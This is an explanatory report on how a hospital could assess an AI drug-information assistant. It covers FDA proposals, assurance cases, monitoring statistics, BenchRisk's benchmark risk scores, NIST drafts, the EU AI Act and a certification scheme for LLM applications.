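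Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is weighing two standards to compare AI devices against: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. The choice could determine whether a device passes. If the median clinician agreed with the panel on 92% of questions and an AI assistant agreed on 95%, the assistant would outperform the median clinician but still disagree with the panel ten times a day when answering 200 questions daily.

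The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a product on one set of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to do this even where its own guidance allows it.

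Innolitics is right that some failures appear only in use, but monitoring finds them after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose the assistant gives one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions and pharmacists review a random 10% of its answers. At 200 questions a day, they would see about one dangerous answer every 50 days, in which time the assistant would have given about ten. That might be acceptable for advice on skin creams, but for insulin the hospital would want most of the evidence before nurses started using the assistant.

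The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions, with widely differing recommendations, and Covington thinks the FDA could take months or years to set formal policy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question whether the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, since US states license doctors.

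## What can a profile contribute to an assurance case?

The hospital may have several kinds of evidence about its assistant, such as a benchmark score, pharmacists' marks and a trial with staff, and must combine them into one decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run oil and gas platforms in British waters have had to write such cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

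### The parts of an assurance case

| Part | What it contains | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the reader should accept | Staff will act on fewer than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions |
| Setting | Where and when the claim applies | This version of the assistant, on adult wards, for doses and interactions of 300 listed drugs |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | Fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, and staff catch at least 90% of those |
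| Evidence | Test results, trials and records | Pharmacists' marks on a random sample of answers |
| Doubts | Reasons the claim may be false or the evidence misleading | Staff may trust the assistant too much to check it |

The hospital should make a claim that evidence could refute. A few weeks of records could refute the claim in the table, but "the assistant is good at medicine" is too vague for any test to refute. *Purpose of Evaluation*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that asking whether a system performs as claimed, within its stated limitations, is more likely to produce a yes-or-no answer.

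Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. It may be evidence that the claim is false, as when a pharmacist finds that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. Or it may only show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the model saw the test questions in training, for example, the claim might still be true, but the score would no longer be a good reason to believe it. The hospital can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or record why it accepts the risk.

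A system can have a written safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. A score of 95% could encourage the same attitude, so the hospital should ask someone with no stake in the purchase to look for reasons to doubt the case.

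### The case for the hospital's assistant

The 95% clinical score is evidence of how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, but it is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. Even if the assistant were 95% accurate on the wards, 5% of its answers would be wrong, and the rate would be below 1% only if fewer than one in five of those wrong answers were dangerous. The score doesn't measure what share of wrong answers are dangerous.

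| Doubt | Evidence or limit that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Staff may ask different questions from those in exams | Pharmacists mark answers to 299 random questions from the wards |
| A right answer may depend on the wording or on luck | The hospital repeats questions and has nurses reword them |
| Staff may act on dangerous answers | Staff take part in a trial that mixes real dangerous answers with good ones |
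| The assistant may answer questions about children or unlisted drugs | The software blocks such questions, and the hospital tests the block |
| The model or the questions may change | Pharmacists review a sample of answers, and the hospital retests before each update |

The random sample already contains staff's own wordings, so it is enough for estimating the overall rate of dangerous answers. Repeating and rewording the questions shows whether the failures are predictable. If the dangerous answers all concern one drug, the hospital can take that drug off the list.

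If the hospital also wants the assistant to flag answers it is unsure of, it would need an especially accurate answer key to test this, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the group that tested agents on twelve reliability metrics. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed airline tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better on predictability.

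The staff trial should also compare the assistant with the reference books that staff use now. Evaluators call this an uplift study, because it measures how much a system improves people's work. Official advice on such studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until 22 February. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.)

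A block on out-of-scope questions needs more testing than a hospital might expect. If the assistant refers all 59 out-of-scope questions in a test to a pharmacist, the hospital can be 95% confident that it refers at least 95% of such questions in general. But if one typed question in ten is out of scope, up to one in 200 of all questions could still get past the block, or about one a day.

The hospital should decide in advance what monitoring result would make it suspend the assistant. Suppose pharmacists review 20 of the 200 daily answers, or about 600 a month, and the hospital suspends the assistant if they find 12 or more dangerous ones in a month. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen in only about 2% of months. If an update tripled the rate to 3%, the hospital would suspend the assistant within a month about 95% of the time. By the end of that month, however, the assistant would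 have given about 180 dangerous answers, and staff would have acted on about 18 of them even if they caught 90%. The hospital therefore also needs to test each update before installing it.

The 95% score is most useful early on, when the hospital is deciding which model to build a case around. It adds little to the finished case, where the random sample is the only good evidence of how often the assistant gives dangerous answers.

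### BenchRisk's list of doubts about benchmarks

Some doubts concern the benchmark itself, and the hospital can start from a published list of these. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a system for scoring how safely people can base decisions on a benchmark. They examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 mitigations, which make these failures less likely or less serious.

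Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement, and the risk it poses is

risk = severity × likelihood

The likelihood starts at 1, as if the failure were certain, and each mitigation reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion. The benchmark gets points for the risk it removes.

One failure mode is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. Its severity is 0.8 and its likelihood starts at 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry group MLCommons, restricts how often developers can run it. This cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 points for the reduction. A second mitigation that halved the remaining likelihood would reduce the risk to 0.12.

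McGregor and colleagues group the failure modes into five dimensions. Longevity is whether the results stay trustworthy over time, correctness is freedom from bias, and comprehensiveness is how well the questions cover the benchmark's stated scope. Consistency is freedom from random variation, and intelligibility is whether users can understand the results. A score of 100 means the benchmark has removed all known risk in that dimension.

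| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private version) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |
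| Wordcraft (a word game) | 8 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 21 | 13 |

AILuminate has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks and Wordcraft the lowest. Most benchmarks did worst on longevity, where only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low longevity scores mostly to the designers' goals. Academic researchers publish their questions so that others can check their work, which also lets developers train models on them.

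MMLU covers 57 subjects but scores only 50 for comprehensiveness, while HellaSwag, a narrow test of sentence completion, scores 59. A narrow test can score higher because any benchmark can do well on this dimension if it is presented as testing only what its questions cover. For 16 of the 26 benchmarks, the developers had done nothing about the risk of defining the task too broadly to cover reasonably well. A hospital can similarly strengthen its own assurance case by making a narrower claim.

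The scores need some caution. When five reviewers independently scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. BenchRisk shares authors with three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues began their list with problems found while building AILuminate and its predecessor, which they acknowledge probably favours the benchmarks they examined first. The scores also rely on what benchmark makers say they do, which was not independently checked.

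A high BenchRisk score doesn't make a benchmark relevant to a particular decision. AILuminate tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests, so it would be a poor substitute for MMLU's clinical questions if the hospital wanted to know whether a model understands medicines. The list of failure modes is probably more useful to the hospital than the scores, because its staff can check which failures could affect their 95%.

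### Claims that a profile supports well

A profile can rule out a model that lacks basic knowledge. If a model got only 70% of MMLU's 265 Clinical Knowledge questions right, the hospital could reasonably drop it without a trial. The hospital should first check that the score reflects what the model knows. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government institutes from nine countries and the EU, warns that a poorly run test can miss abilities a model has. A pharmacist could read all 80 or so wrong answers in about four hours and see whether the errors came from the model, the prompt or the answer key.

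The same document says that automated tests can be particularly valuable as "a baseline or screening tool" alongside regular human review. Screening works because the two mistakes it can make have different consequences. The hospital can probably replace a good model it wrongly rejects with another as good, and if it wrongly accepts a bad one because of a high score, later tests in its assurance case may still catch the problem.

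Subject scores can also guide further testing. Suppose the model scores 95% in Clinical Knowledge but 84% in Nutrition. The hospital might ask pharmacists to mark the model's answers to extra questions about tube feeding and vitamins. The low score could be due to chance, but the hospital doesn't need to be sure before acting, because the extra marking takes only a few hours.

A profile is also useful for comparing versions of a model, because both versions can answer the same questions. Suppose an update lowers the number of correct answers from 252 of the 265 questions to 236. The new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and four right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 650 comparisons, so the hospital should delay the update. Even a saturated benchmark, which can't separate the best models,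 can show that one of them has got worse.

An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that an update is safe. The new version might answer ten fewer questions about heart drugs correctly and ten more about anatomy.

### When errors are cheap and easy to spot

Some uses need so little accuracy that a profile can be enough for the hospital to go ahead. Suppose the assistant only suggests which guideline to open. A right suggestion saves a nurse two minutes, and a wrong one wastes one minute before she notices and searches for herself. The assistant saves time overall if more than a third of its suggestions are right. Over 200 suggestions, it would save about six hours at 95% accuracy and nearly five at 80%, so the hospital would make the same decision even if the benchmark score were 15 points too high.

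Researchers at Princeton University say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work that a person checks but inadequate for work it does alone.

A human check helps only if staff can spot errors easily. A nurse who wants a guideline on diabetes will notice at once if she opens one on asthma, but a wrong dose may look just like a right one. To catch wrong doses she would have to look up every one, and then the assistant would save her no time. The same 95% accuracy should therefore count for much more when the assistant finds guidelines than when it answers questions about doses.

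Errors that do little harm at first can also become more harmful as people's habits change. If the assistant showed a summary beside each guideline, busy nurses might start to read only the summary, and a mistake in it could reach a patient. The hospital could prevent this by having the assistant show only links.

### What official and proposed schemes ask for

None of the main schemes accepts a general benchmark score as sufficient evidence that a system is fit for a particular use, and neither do EASA's draft rules or the FDA's proposals. They differ in the evidence they require instead.

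The guidance closest to benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. It covers defining objectives, choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that introduced the draft, says such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. The advice is voluntary. Comments closed in March, and no final version seems to have appeared.

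In Princeton University's comment on the draft, researchers support NIST's advice to report qualified claims and ask it to go further. They want evaluators to treat reliability as a separate objective, run each task several times and vary the wording. They also want NIST to warn that higher accuracy doesn't imply higher reliability. If NIST agrees, a hospital would learn much more from a report that follows the advice than from a subject score, but it would still have to show that the tasks tested resemble its own.

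A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft also warns that a system tuned to do well on a benchmark may not do as well in the real world. PYMNTS reports that NIST has told people not to read too much into the early results of its own blind tests, because the programme has few datasets so far.

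The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to uses rather than to models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery. The Act's own list doesn't include drug-information assistants, so one would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside review.

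For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires test data that are sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. These duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's assistant if it were a medical device.

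The EU AI Act sets no accuracy threshold, so a developer has to justify its own. The developer could include a benchmark score in its evidence, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. But a developer that submitted only an MMLU profile would struggle to explain why a threshold on exam questions is appropriate for a system that advises nurses about doses.

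The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, model evaluations under the code's safety chapter should demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. That chapter covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, so meeting it wouldn't show that a model gives good advice about medicines.

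Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose something closer to a traditional certificate in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026). A certification authority names one property of one application, such as the security of the files it writes, and lists the kinds of behaviour compatible with that property. An accredited laboratory then gathers evidence on the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses and its finished output. If a developer keeps the training secret, the laboratory can leave that part out. The certificate includes the evidence, so a buyer can inspect it.

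The researchers tried the scheme on software that checks the security of cloud systems. One part, which explains technical results to ordinary users, failed the readability test because it used too many unfamiliar words. Another part chooses the most relevant security checks from a list. When the researchers shuffled the list, the four models they tested changed between about 52% and 76% of their choices on average. The researchers didn't rerun the list in the same order, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these changes.

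A certificate under this scheme can be very weak. If the authority sets no limit on how much shuffling may affect the choices, an application could be certified even though shuffling changes 64% of them. In the security test, each model wrote ten files, and one secure file was enough to pass. Code Llama, an older model from Meta, passed with one of its prompts although nine of the ten files were insecure. This rule makes sense if the software generates several files and automatically keeps a secure one, but a nurse usually sees only one answer. A medical assistant that was right 26% of the time would have a 95% chance of passing a test that required one right answer in ten.

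Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's real-world use is still limited, partly because the authority has to define every compatible behaviour by hand. That would be especially hard for the hospital's assistant, since a good answer to a nurse can take many forms, including a question about the patient's weight.
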